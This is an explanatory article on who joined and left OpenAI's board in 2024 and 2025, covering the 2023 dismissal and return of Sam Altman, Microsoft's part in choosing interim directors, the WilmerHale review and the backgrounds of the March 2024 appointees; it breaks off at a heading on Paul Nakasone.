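# OpenAI's board appointments of 2024 and 2025: who joined, who left and what their backgrounds show

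## What does OpenAI's board do, and who sat on it from 2024 to 2025?

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and is still controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which was called OpenAI, Inc. until October 2025. A small board of directors governs the Foundation and, through it, the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned to the job within days. After the crisis, the board had only three directors. It had ten by January 2025, and two of them left before the end of that year.

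### A board without shareholders

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders, and its founding certificate forbids any private person to profit from its assets. The nonprofit's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

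OpenAI's directors choose their own colleagues and successors because there are no shareholders to elect them. The nonprofit's early bylaws, filed with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) at California's registry of charities, make the directors its only voting members. They elect directors by majority vote, fill vacancies, set the number of seats, and can remove a director with or without cause. The text is out of date in at least one respect, because it caps the board at seven. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*, the board had eight members by 2019, so the directors must have lifted the cap, as the bylaws allow.

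The directors' legal duties follow from the nonprofit form. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), they owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. Those beneficiaries are, in principle, everyone alive, and they can't practically hold the directors to account themselves. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives the state's attorney general the job of representing them (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that operate in that state. A director who puts investors ahead of the mission could therefore face scrutiny from both attorneys general, though they see far less of the company than an insider does.

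The board's most direct power is over the chief executive. Under the early bylaws, the board can remove the nonprofit's officers without giving a reason. To do so, any two directors can call a special meeting on 48 hours' notice. A majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides.

Investors had a claim on part of OpenAI's profits but no say in who ran the company. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, and employees, Microsoft and venture capital firms owned stakes in it. Fortune (2023) reported, based on a map of the corporate structure, that the nonprofit held full governance rights over the subsidiary.

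### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Three of its six members worked at OpenAI: Altman himself, the company's president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave both his job and the board because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, and that Brockman would give up the chair. Investors had no advance notice. Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). He was chief executive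 again but had no board seat while the law firm WilmerHale reviewed his dismissal. D'Angelo was the only one of the six directors to stay. The interim board consisted of him, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

The episode showed that the board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but lacked the practical power to make the dismissal last. Employees could leave and investors could withhold money, which was enough to reverse the decision without a court ruling. If the company lost its staff and funding, the nonprofit would have little left to control. Anyone who joined the board after that knew its formal powers had not been enough.

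### The recapitalization of October 2025

OpenAI changed the structure beneath its board on 28 October 2025, in what it calls its recapitalization. It had first proposed to take the business out of the nonprofit's control, but changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company legally required to pursue a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI Group has its own board, but the Foundation appoints all of its directors and can replace them at any time. Every Foundation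 director also joined the company's board except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's meetings without a vote. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid fragmented governance.

The Foundation has some powers beyond appointing directors. Under the California memorandum, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission or sell its material assets, and, with some exceptions, to issue new shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors.

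Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, described the result as the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaign group Not For Private Gain, whose members include a former OpenAI employee, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal but found two weaknesses in the power to hire and fire the company's directors.

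One is that shareholders can also remove those directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Given the shareholdings of October 2025, this threat looks modest. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, it would take about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, including Microsoft's, to pass. New share issues could lower that fraction by shrinking the Foundation's stake.

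The overlap between the boards is the more serious weakness. The Foundation's directors are supposed to oversee the company's directors, but all but one of them are the same people. The campaigners argue that the Foundation's control would mean almost nothing if these directors came to think of themselves mainly as directors of the company. To address this, the attorneys general required annual training for directors who serve on both boards and, within a year, a second director who serves only the Foundation. Training seems a weak safeguard against conflicting loyalties. The overlap also makes the choice of directors matter more, because so much depends on how the same few people behave in two roles.

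The rule for dismissing the chief executive changed too. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a newsletter item on evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough, but dismissal now requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. The analysis came from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk.

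The new threshold is higher, but by less than the change from a majority to two-thirds suggests. The Foundation had nine directors in October 2025, so the old rule would have required five votes. If nobody else sat on the company's board, seven directors could vote under the new rule, which excludes Altman, an employee, and Kolter, who has no vote at the company. Two-thirds of seven, rounded up, is also five. A majority of the Foundation's directors could also take the longer route of replacing the company's directors and leaving the dismissal to the new ones.

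### Arrivals and departures

The table starts from the interim board and gives the size of the nonprofit's board after each change.

| Date | Change | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Interim board: Bret Taylor (chair), Larry Summers, Adam D'Angelo | 3 |
| 8 March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, join; Sam Altman regains his seat | 7 |
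| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone, retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joins | 8 |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joins | 9 |
| 14 January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi, founder of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners, joins | 10 |
| Between January and October 2025 | Fidji Simo leaves | 9 |
| November 2025 | Larry Summers resigns | 8 |

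OpenAI (2024) named seven board members in March 2024: the sitting members Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, three new directors, and Altman, who was returning. Some press reports put the total at eight. The later peak of ten is easier to confirm. McKay, in *Adebayo Ogunlesi Joins OpenAI’s Board of Directors*, gave that count with Ogunlesi included and still listed Simo as a member.

Simo's exit is the only change without a firm date. The technology site Neowin listed nine directors when the recapitalization closed, including Summers but not Simo, so Simo had left by late October 2025. Summers left in November, according to the news site GeekWire, which listed the other eight as directors in May 2026.

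Of those eight, only Altman and D'Angelo had served before the crisis. Half of the directors on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023 worked at OpenAI. By the end of 2025 only Altman did, and OpenAI classed the other seven as independent, meaning that they were not employees and met the company's rules on financial ties. Not For Private Gain disputes whether all seven deserve that label, because some have dealings with OpenAI through other businesses.

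The order in which directors joined also matters, because each new director gets a vote on later appointments. The three members of the interim board could decide the March 2024 appointments themselves. After that, the board had seven members, including Altman, and the original three were a minority. Unless Altman stood aside or the board had changed its election rules, he had a vote on the appointments of Nakasone, Kolter and Ogunlesi, whose job as directors includes deciding whether to keep him as chief executive.

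The board has grown again since. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation had added two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. On 9 September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board only, bringing it to eleven members if nobody has left. This is the latest known change as of early December 2026.

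## How were the new directors chosen?

Altman, Microsoft and the old directors bargained over the interim board during the five days of the crisis. Many of their private messages later entered the court record through Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI has disclosed far less about how the interim board recruited the directors who joined from March 2024 onward.

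### Bargaining over the interim board

Altman was willing to return, but he wanted the directors who had dismissed him to resign. Fortune (2023) reported that by 19 November 2023, two days after the dismissal, those directors had agreed in principle to step down but had not done so. They were vetting possible successors, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, led the talks between the factions.

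Altman's allies were looking for directors too. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb and a close friend of Altman, was advising him along with other Silicon Valley executives. Albergotti (2023) reported in *Wide search for new OpenAI directors underway* that the group approached a long list of people in technology, including Bret Taylor, entrepreneur Eric Ries and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had once sat on OpenAI's board. Taylor also helped to plan the board he later chaired. In texts from the weekend after the dismissal, he, Altman and Nadella discussed a board that would include Taylor and suit all three of them, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*.

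Only the four remaining directors could appoint new members, so they still had some bargaining power. Altman asked for a board seat and they refused, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023). Fortune described Summers as the surprise addition to the board.

### The text messages of 21 November

On 21 November, the day the two sides reached a deal, Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Nadella later added Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, to the thread. The first public version of the thread had the unsuccessful candidates' names blacked out. Most of those names became public in May 2026, when Nadella testified at the Oakland trial of Musk's lawsuit.

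Altman began the day hoping for a board of five. According to GeekWire's account of the redacted thread, Nadella asked whether the plan was still Summers, one other person and "you three", which suggests that it still included a seat for Altman. Altman replied that Summers was confirmed and the other seats were open. He then asked whether Nadella would accept a particular candidate, and Nadella answered "No".

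Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, the former chief executive of Google Cloud, whom GeekWire identified from the unredacted messages. The order of the messages suggests that Altman had been asking about her too. Nadella also opposed Bing Gordon, a video-game executive and venture investor whom Scott had suggested. Gordon had spent 14 years on Amazon's board and still had ties to the company. Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their links to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI.

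The table lists the candidates that GeekWire identified in the unredacted thread, apart from the three who formed the interim board.

| Candidate | Background | Who raised the name | Response in the thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former chief executive of Google Cloud | Probably Altman | Nadella and Scott opposed her |
| Bing Gordon | Former Amazon director | Scott | Nadella opposed him |
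| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Unclear | Scott called her "great" and Nadella liked the message |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Nadella | None reported |
| Ursula Burns | Former chief executive of Xerox | Nadella | None reported |
| Anne Sweeney | Former president of Disney-ABC Television Group | Smith | None reported |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former chief marketing officer of Netflix | Smith | Scott agreed |
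| Amy Rao | Co-chair of Human Rights Watch | Scott | None reported |
| Emilie Choi | President of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase | Scott | None reported |
| Julia Hartz | Co-founder of the ticketing company Eventbrite | Scott | None reported |
| Ciporra Herman | Former finance executive at Facebook | Scott | None reported |
| Maynard Webb | Former chief executive of the call-centre company LiveOps | Scott | None reported |
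| Jeff Weiner | Former chief executive of LinkedIn | Scott | None reported |
| Kevin Scott | Microsoft's chief technology officer | Himself, as a joke | Nadella disliked the idea |

Almost everyone on the list had made a career in business, and nobody on it was known for work on AI safety. When Microsoft's executives explained why they preferred a candidate, they mostly talked about temperament. Smith described Sweeney as "solid, thoughtful, calm" and Kilgore as firm, practical and a good listener. The only objections to outside candidates on the list concerned Microsoft's competitors. Nothing in GeekWire's account suggests that the four men discussed which candidates would best serve the nonprofit's mission.

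Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a safety background. Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that the challenge was to find a board with enough "maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". The WilmerHale review partly supports his view, because it attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust in Altman and not to concerns about product safety. But besides avoiding another botched dismissal, the new directors would have to oversee a company building a technology that OpenAI itself regards as dangerous if mishandled, and for that they would need to understand the technology as well as be mature. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified for Musk that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors, Piedmont Exedra reported.

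Later that day Altman proposed a smaller board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Smith objected to Summers, calling him smart "but so mercurial" and too risky. The new board was to investigate Altman's dismissal, and Smith worried that Altman's future would depend on Summers. For the nonprofit, this was arguably a reason to appoint Summers, because a director whose verdict nobody could predict was better placed to investigate Altman than a reliable ally. Altman wrote that he would accept the arrangement to save the company, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number. OpenAI announced the three directors that night.

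### The search for a larger board

The interim board was to vet and appoint a board of up to nine people, according to a report in The Verge cited by Fortune (2023). Taylor set out the criteria on 29 November, in messages to staff that he and Altman published together. He promised a diverse board whose experience would run "from technology to safety to policy". Microsoft would get a non-voting observer, someone who may attend board meetings and see the papers.

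NDTV, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI was looking for six new directors and that its investors were unlikely to get a seat. The Decoder expected Microsoft and the venture firms Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures to be among the investors left out. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI would choose the new board "fairly quickly", Time reported. The first three new directors joined more than three months later. The board later grew past the reported limit of nine.

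Fortune, citing Bloomberg, also mentioned former Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer, philanthropist Laurene Powell Jobs and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as possible directors. None of them joined, and none appears among the candidates that GeekWire identified in the thread. Evidently, several lists drawn up by people with different interests were circulating at once.

After Toner and McCauley left, the board consisted of three white men. In mid-December 2023, the US Congressional Black Caucus urged OpenAI to diversify it quickly. Altman and Taylor replied on 5 January 2024 that this was a priority and that OpenAI was working with an executive search firm, according to Republic World's *OpenAI answers CBC concerns on lack of diversity in board* (2024). This is the only known account of recruiters being involved in the process. OpenAI has not made public the firm's name, the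 instructions it received or its list of candidates.

Kay Firth-Butterfield, a specialist in AI governance, had told VentureBeat that the interim board should choose its search firm with particular care and be open about its selection categories and decisions. OpenAI published broad categories but said little about its decisions. When Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo joined, it cited their experience of leading global organisations and dealing with complex regulation, along with their backgrounds in technology, nonprofits and board governance. It did not mention safety, which Taylor had named in November. OpenAI called the three appointments a first step, so it may have meant to add safety expertise later, but it did not explain how it had found these three or say whom it had passed over.

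### How much influence did Microsoft have?

Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over the nonprofit's board despite having no formal role in its governance. GeekWire went nearly as far, describing the redacted messages as closer to a "shadow veto".

According to GeekWire's trial coverage, Nadella answered that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views, which the board could have ignored. He said people often consult him about their boards. He also pointed out that Microsoft had put forward 14 names and only one of them, Desmond-Hellmann, ever became a director, Lopatto (2026) reported in The Verge.

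The appointments alone can't show that Microsoft had a veto. Greene and Gordon, whom Microsoft didn't favour, never joined the board, but neither did most of the candidates its executives liked, including Johnson, Kilgore and Sweeney.

Microsoft seems to have had more say than an ordinary adviser, but not a true veto. Altman asked whether a candidate would be acceptable to Nadella, and later whether Microsoft could live with the final three. He was asking for consent, which he wouldn't have needed to do if he only wanted ideas. But when Smith, one of Microsoft's most senior executives, objected to Summers, the objection failed.

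The board could have ignored the names Nadella suggested, as he said, but the risk of losing OpenAI's staff to Microsoft, its largest investor, was much harder to ignore. During the crisis Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and all of OpenAI's other employees. Toner testified that the offer made the staff's threat to leave more credible and gave Altman "significantly more leverage" to demand his job back, California Insider reported.

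Nadella suggested Desmond-Hellmann on 21 November 2023, and she joined the board three and a half months later. Her appointment looks like the strongest evidence for Musk's side, but the sequence doesn't prove that Nadella's suggestion caused it. In the meantime OpenAI had hired a search firm, and the decision was up to three interim directors, including D'Angelo, who had sat on the board that dismissed Altman. She was also an obvious candidate, because OpenAI was under public pressure to appoint women and wanted people who had run large organisations and understood nonprofits. Few people fit that description as well as a former head of the Gates Foundation, so several people could easily have suggested her independently.

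It is also plausible that the suggestion helped. It went directly to Altman, who was in close contact with Taylor, and Microsoft could have mentioned her again later through its observer, though no public evidence shows that anyone did. The search firm's list, the board's minutes or testimony from the directors who made the appointment might settle the question.

Taylor testified, but the press accounts of his testimony don't mention recruitment. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported his explanation of who sits on each of OpenAI's two boards. Lopatto's notes cover his evidence on OpenAI's finances, the recapitalization and Musk's attempt to buy the company. GeekWire describes the exhibits as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims, so Musk's lawyers had good reason to produce any message connecting Nadella's suggestion to the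 later appointment. No such message appears in the reporting, which is weak evidence against a direct link.

The evidence of Altman's own influence is stronger. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, used the texts to question whether the nonprofit's board could really appoint and dismiss OpenAI's executives. Altman replied that he had needed reassurance before he would come back, and that the board that dismissed him had appointed the new members. Neither answer contradicts Molo's point, because the old directors made the appointments while Altman, whose return the staff were demanding, was negotiating over who would replace them. Two of the people he proposed, Taylor and Summers, then formed the committee that oversaw the inquiry into his dismissal. Altman also made real concessions. He gave up his seat for the time being and accepted both the inquiry and a director whom Microsoft's president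 considered a danger to him.

The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

### The five directors without a known origin

No comparable record exists for Seligman, Simo, Nakasone, Kolter or Ogunlesi. None of them appears in GeekWire's list from the thread or in the November 2023 press reports of candidates. It is not public who proposed them, whether the search firm found them, which other candidates were considered or how the directors voted. It is also not known whether the firm was still working for OpenAI when Nakasone, Kolter and Ogunlesi joined, or what part Altman, who was a director again by then, played in choosing them.

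When OpenAI announced each appointment, it explained why the new director was suitable, but not why the board preferred that person to other candidates. A company could give such reasons for anyone it appointed. Without a list of the other candidates, the best evidence of what the board was looking for is what these five people had done before and the work the board gave them after they joined.

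## Who joined in March 2024, and why did Altman return with them?

On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had finished its review of Altman's dismissal and that Altman would rejoin the board, along with three new directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. His return had to wait for the review because the interim board could hardly have given him a seat while lawyers were still investigating him. Because the three outsiders joined with him, he was one of seven directors instead of one of four.

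### The WilmerHale review

A special committee led by Taylor and Summers hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Over three months, the firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, OpenAI executives and advisers to the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the lawyers examined the management and governance issues that people had brought to the old board, plus others the lawyers identified themselves.

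The lawyers concluded that Altman was dismissed because trust between him and the directors had broken down. They said the directors acted hurriedly, without warning the main people affected, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. The directors believed that removing him would ease the company's management problems, and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI. WilmerHale nevertheless found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but also that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

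The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal allowed the interim board to keep him, but it was equally consistent with letting him go. A board can have good reason to replace a chief executive even when his conduct doesn't force it to.

WilmerHale also found that the old board's public statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and reasons. The lawyers therefore confirmed that the directors dismissed Altman over a lack of candour, but the summary contains no finding on whether the accusation was true.

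WilmerHale's best-known finding, as OpenAI reported it, was that the directors had not acted out of worry about safety, security, the speed of the company's work, its finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners. It is similarly limited, because it concerns the directors' motives and doesn't establish that the products were safe or the finances sound. Taylor went further on a call with reporters that day, saying that the review had found no evidence of financial or safety wrongdoing, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter, thezvi. The Post added that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, was still investigating whether OpenAI had misled its investors.

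Taylor announced that "we have unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. If "we" meant the whole interim board, it included D'Angelo, who had helped to dismiss Altman four months earlier. D'Angelo's support is arguably better evidence in Altman's favour than anything in the summary, because he had served on the old board and knew its case. But he may simply have judged that OpenAI could not survive a second dismissal.

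### Criticism of the review

OpenAI published only a short summary. In *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, Gerut (2024) pointed out that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust or how the problem escalated into a dismissal.

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the investigation had produced no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors had been briefed orally on the details, but someone involved disputed this. If Altman's recollection is wrong, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo may have learned little about the evidence before joining a board that had just endorsed its chief executive.

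Other critics objected to how the lawyers gathered that evidence. One person WilmerHale interviewed told the Washington Post that the firm had offered no way to share information confidentially. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, took this to mean that nobody wanted a real investigation. He also quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had heard that the inquiry covered little beyond the dismissal. OpenAI said the scope was wider and included issues the lawyers had identified themselves.

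Mowshowitz's conclusion is too strong for evidence from a few anonymous people, but the practical problem is serious. Altman was chief executive throughout the inquiry, and an employee with a complaint about him had to take it to lawyers hired by a committee of the company's board, without knowing whether Altman would find out. Under those conditions, investigators are likely to hear less criticism than people have.

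Toner and McCauley both gave evidence to the review. Business Insider reported that they still stood by the dismissal in a May 2024 article for The Economist, citing senior leaders who had told the board that Altman created a "toxic culture of lying".

Toner gave more detail on a podcast the same week. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that the four directors took years to conclude that they couldn't believe what Altman told them, because he had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. The conflict escalated after October 2023, when she co-published a paper that described the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival AI company, more favourably than OpenAI's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. On the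 March press call, Altman had apologised for how he handled parts of his relationship with a former director, probably Toner.

Toner also alleged that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Given this allegation, both sides could claim to be right about safety. WilmerHale could reasonably treat it as a question of trust, because the complaint was that Altman had misled the board. But it would also have been a safety problem, because a board can't oversee safety processes if it has false information about them.

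Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist within days. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern required replacing Altman, and that Toner and McCauley had given it ample input. In response to Toner's claim that nobody told the board about the release of ChatGPT, they wrote that ChatGPT had begun as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This might explain why nobody told the board, but it doesn't contradict her claim.

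They also vouched for Altman, saying they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" during six months of nearly daily contact, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). This is weak evidence about his earlier conduct. Toner and McCauley complained about how he had treated a different board over several years, and for about half of those six months he knew lawyers were investigating his relations with that board.

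The former directors repeated their criticism under oath in May 2026. Fortune (2026) listed Toner and McCauley among the witnesses at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that former directors had faulted Altman's honesty and integrity. OpenAI won the case, but the verdict did not address whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

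### Why Altman regained his seat

Lessin's *So Where's That New OpenAI Board?* described the agreement that ended the crisis as a deal for a new board, which Altman would not join initially, and an independent review of the old board's allegations. That wording suggests that his return was likely from the start, provided the review found nothing serious.

OpenAI published its reasoning for rehiring Altman as chief executive but gave no separate reason for returning him to the board. The special committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire him, and OpenAI then announced that "Sam Altman, as CEO" would rejoin the board.

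The board may have thought that Altman's return needed no explanation. Chief executives commonly sit on the boards of American companies, partly because they know the business better than the outside directors do. That argument is weaker at OpenAI, where former directors had complained about the information Altman gave them. He could also have attended meetings and answered questions without having a vote.

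Brockman's case suggests that Altman regained his seat because he was chief executive. Brockman had also lost his seat in November 2023, the review covered his removal too, and the interim board expressed full confidence in both men. Gerut reported that both would rejoin the board, but OpenAI named only Altman. If the interim board had wanted to reverse the November removals, it would presumably have restored Brockman as well.

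### Sue Desmond-Hellmann

Desmond-Hellmann, who was 66 when she joined, is a physician who specialised in cancer. She became president of product development at the biotechnology company Genentech, where, according to OpenAI, she played a leading role in developing the first gene-targeted cancer drugs. From 2009 to 2014 she was chancellor of the University of California, San Francisco, a public university devoted to medicine and the health sciences, and the first woman to hold the post. She then ran the Gates Foundation, one of the world's largest charities, until 2020.

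She also had long experience as a director, having served on the boards of Facebook, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble and the Gates Medical Research Institute. In March 2024 she was on the board of the drugmaker Pfizer and belonged to the council that advises the US president on science and technology.

Her years at the Gates Foundation were obviously relevant to OpenAI, whose nonprofit also has a broad public mission and no shareholders. Her work on drugs may be just as relevant. A drug company must show a regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and trials can end a promising project after years of work. In 2024, American AI companies needed no comparable approval to release a new model. Someone with her background might expect more evidence of safety than a software executive would, although we can't infer from it how she has voted.

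As a Facebook director, she had less power over the chief executive than OpenAI's directors have, at least on paper. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, controls most of the shareholder votes, so the board can advise and question him but can't realistically remove him.

Nadella had suggested her to Altman in November 2023.

### Nicole Seligman

Seligman is a lawyer who moved into corporate management. She clerked for US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall and later became a litigation partner at the Washington firm Williams & Connolly. Her clients there included Bill and Hillary Clinton and Oliver North, the White House aide prosecuted over the Iran-Contra affair.

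She became general counsel at Sony, responsible for legal and compliance work worldwide. Singh and Bajwa reported in *Factbox-Who are OpenAI's new board members?* that she was president of Sony Entertainment from 2014 to 2016. She was also president of Sony's American business at the same time.

In March 2024 she was a director of three listed companies: the media group Paramount Global, the gene therapy developer MeiraGTx and the space company Intuitive Machines. She had been a director of Viacom until 2019, when it merged with CBS to form the company later called Paramount. She had leadership roles at two New York nonprofits, the Schwarzman Animal Medical Center and The Doe Fund.

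As Gerut reported, Seligman chaired the nominations and corporate governance committee at Intuitive Machines. This was one of her least prominent posts, but it may have been the most relevant. OpenAI needed someone with that experience because its directors elect their own colleagues and the interim board was rewriting its rules. As a former litigator, Seligman would also have been well qualified to question WilmerHale about its methods, but she joined only after the firm's review was over.

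### Fidji Simo

Simo, who is French, was the only one of the three then running a large company. She had spent a decade at Facebook and, according to Singh and Bajwa, headed the Facebook app from 2019 to 2021. OpenAI said she oversaw products including the News Feed, Groups, Video, Marketplace, Dating and advertising. She then moved to Instacart, where she was chief executive and board chair. She was also a director of Shopify, whose software runs online shops.

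Her nonprofit work was in medicine. She founded the Metrodora Institute, a clinic and research foundation for disorders that involve the nervous and immune systems, and was president of the Metrodora Foundation.

Simo's career was the closest of the three to OpenAI's commercial business. ChatGPT was a consumer product with a very large audience, and she had managed one of the few products with a larger one. She also knew how to make money from such an audience with advertising. These skills were at least as useful for running OpenAI as for supervising it, and she later left the board for an executive job at the company.

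### New rules and committees

On the same day, the interim board adopted new corporate governance guidelines and strengthened OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy. It also created a hotline for employees and contractors to report concerns anonymously, and added several committees. The only one OpenAI named was Mission & Strategy, which was to focus on carrying out and advancing the company's core mission.

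Large listed companies normally have most of these arrangements. OpenAI was putting some of them in place more than eight years after its founding, when ChatGPT had already made it one of the world's best-known companies.

Two of the changes correspond closely to complaints about the period before the dismissal. The change on conflicts of interest relates to Toner's claim that Altman hadn't disclosed his ownership of the startup fund. She also said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. An anonymous hotline could protect people in that position, and WilmerHale had reportedly not offered its witnesses that kind of protection.

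A hotline is of little use to an employee with a complaint about the chief executive if the reports go to his subordinates. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would receive the reports, or what had changed in the conflict policy.

The changes also left a serious obstacle to criticism in place. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the equity of departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision. Former employees are valuable witnesses because they usually have less to fear from a manager than current ones do, but at OpenAI they could lose much of their wealth by speaking freely.

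OpenAI did not announce in March which committees the three women would join. When the board formed the Safety and Security Committee that May, Seligman joined it alongside Taylor, D'Angelo and Altman.

### How people received the appointments

Before these appointments, the board had been all male for more than three months. In November, Fortune (2023) had written that OpenAI "sent a damning message by not prioritizing diversity first". Women now held three of the seven seats, up from two of six on the board that dismissed Altman. Mowshowitz noted that the announcement came on International Women's Day.

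Fortune had also criticised the interim board's lack of expertise. Greg Lau, head of board advisory at RSR Partners, told the magazine that Taylor and Summers would bring order but that OpenAI needed directors who knew more about AI and the debate over its future. Fortune added that the board needed legal and cybersecurity knowledge. Seligman brought the legal knowledge. The board still had no cybersecurity specialist or AI researcher, and it recruited one of each by August.

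Mowshowitz's main complaint in thezvi was the lack of AI expertise. He found no sign that any of the three women understood the technology or had ever expressed a view on AI safety. He was particularly concerned about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The old board had included Toner, Sutskever and Brockman, who could check what Altman told them about the technology and its dangers. Mowshowitz thought D'Angelo came closest to filling that role on the new board. He wanted at least one more director with strong technical knowledge and one committed advocate on existential risk.

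Mowshowitz's point about technical knowledge is mostly fair. Simo had managed products such as the News Feed, which use machine learning to choose what each person sees, so she had some familiarity with AI. But managing such products doesn't prepare someone to challenge a researcher's claim about what a new model might be able to do. We can infer less from the lack of public statements on safety. Mowshowitz acknowledged that many people worry about existential risk once someone raises the subject, so the new directors might too. But he thought it equally possible that OpenAI had chosen them because they did not care.

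He also doubted that such busy people would have time to learn. Seligman sat on three other company boards, while Simo ran Instacart and sat on Shopify's board. A director who starts without technical knowledge has to get most of it from the company's own staff, which makes it harder to judge management's claims independently.

The three did have advantages over the directors they effectively replaced. They had no known close ties to Altman, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor had gained a seat. Mowshowitz also thought they had the "gravitas the old board lacked", which could matter a good deal in another crisis. In 2023 the directors never gave a convincing public explanation for dismissing Altman. A former head of the Gates Foundation and a former general counsel of Sony would probably get a more patient hearing, and might prepare their case better.

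Gwern was more pessimistic and predicted that Altman's loyalists would gradually replace the uncommitted outsiders until he had a secure majority. The changes in membership since then offer only limited support for this. Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman were still directors in May 2026, and Brockman, the most obvious loyalist, had not returned to the board. But OpenAI does not publish how its directors vote, so the public can't tell whether either woman has ever opposed Altman on anything important.

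## Why did OpenAI appoint Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA?

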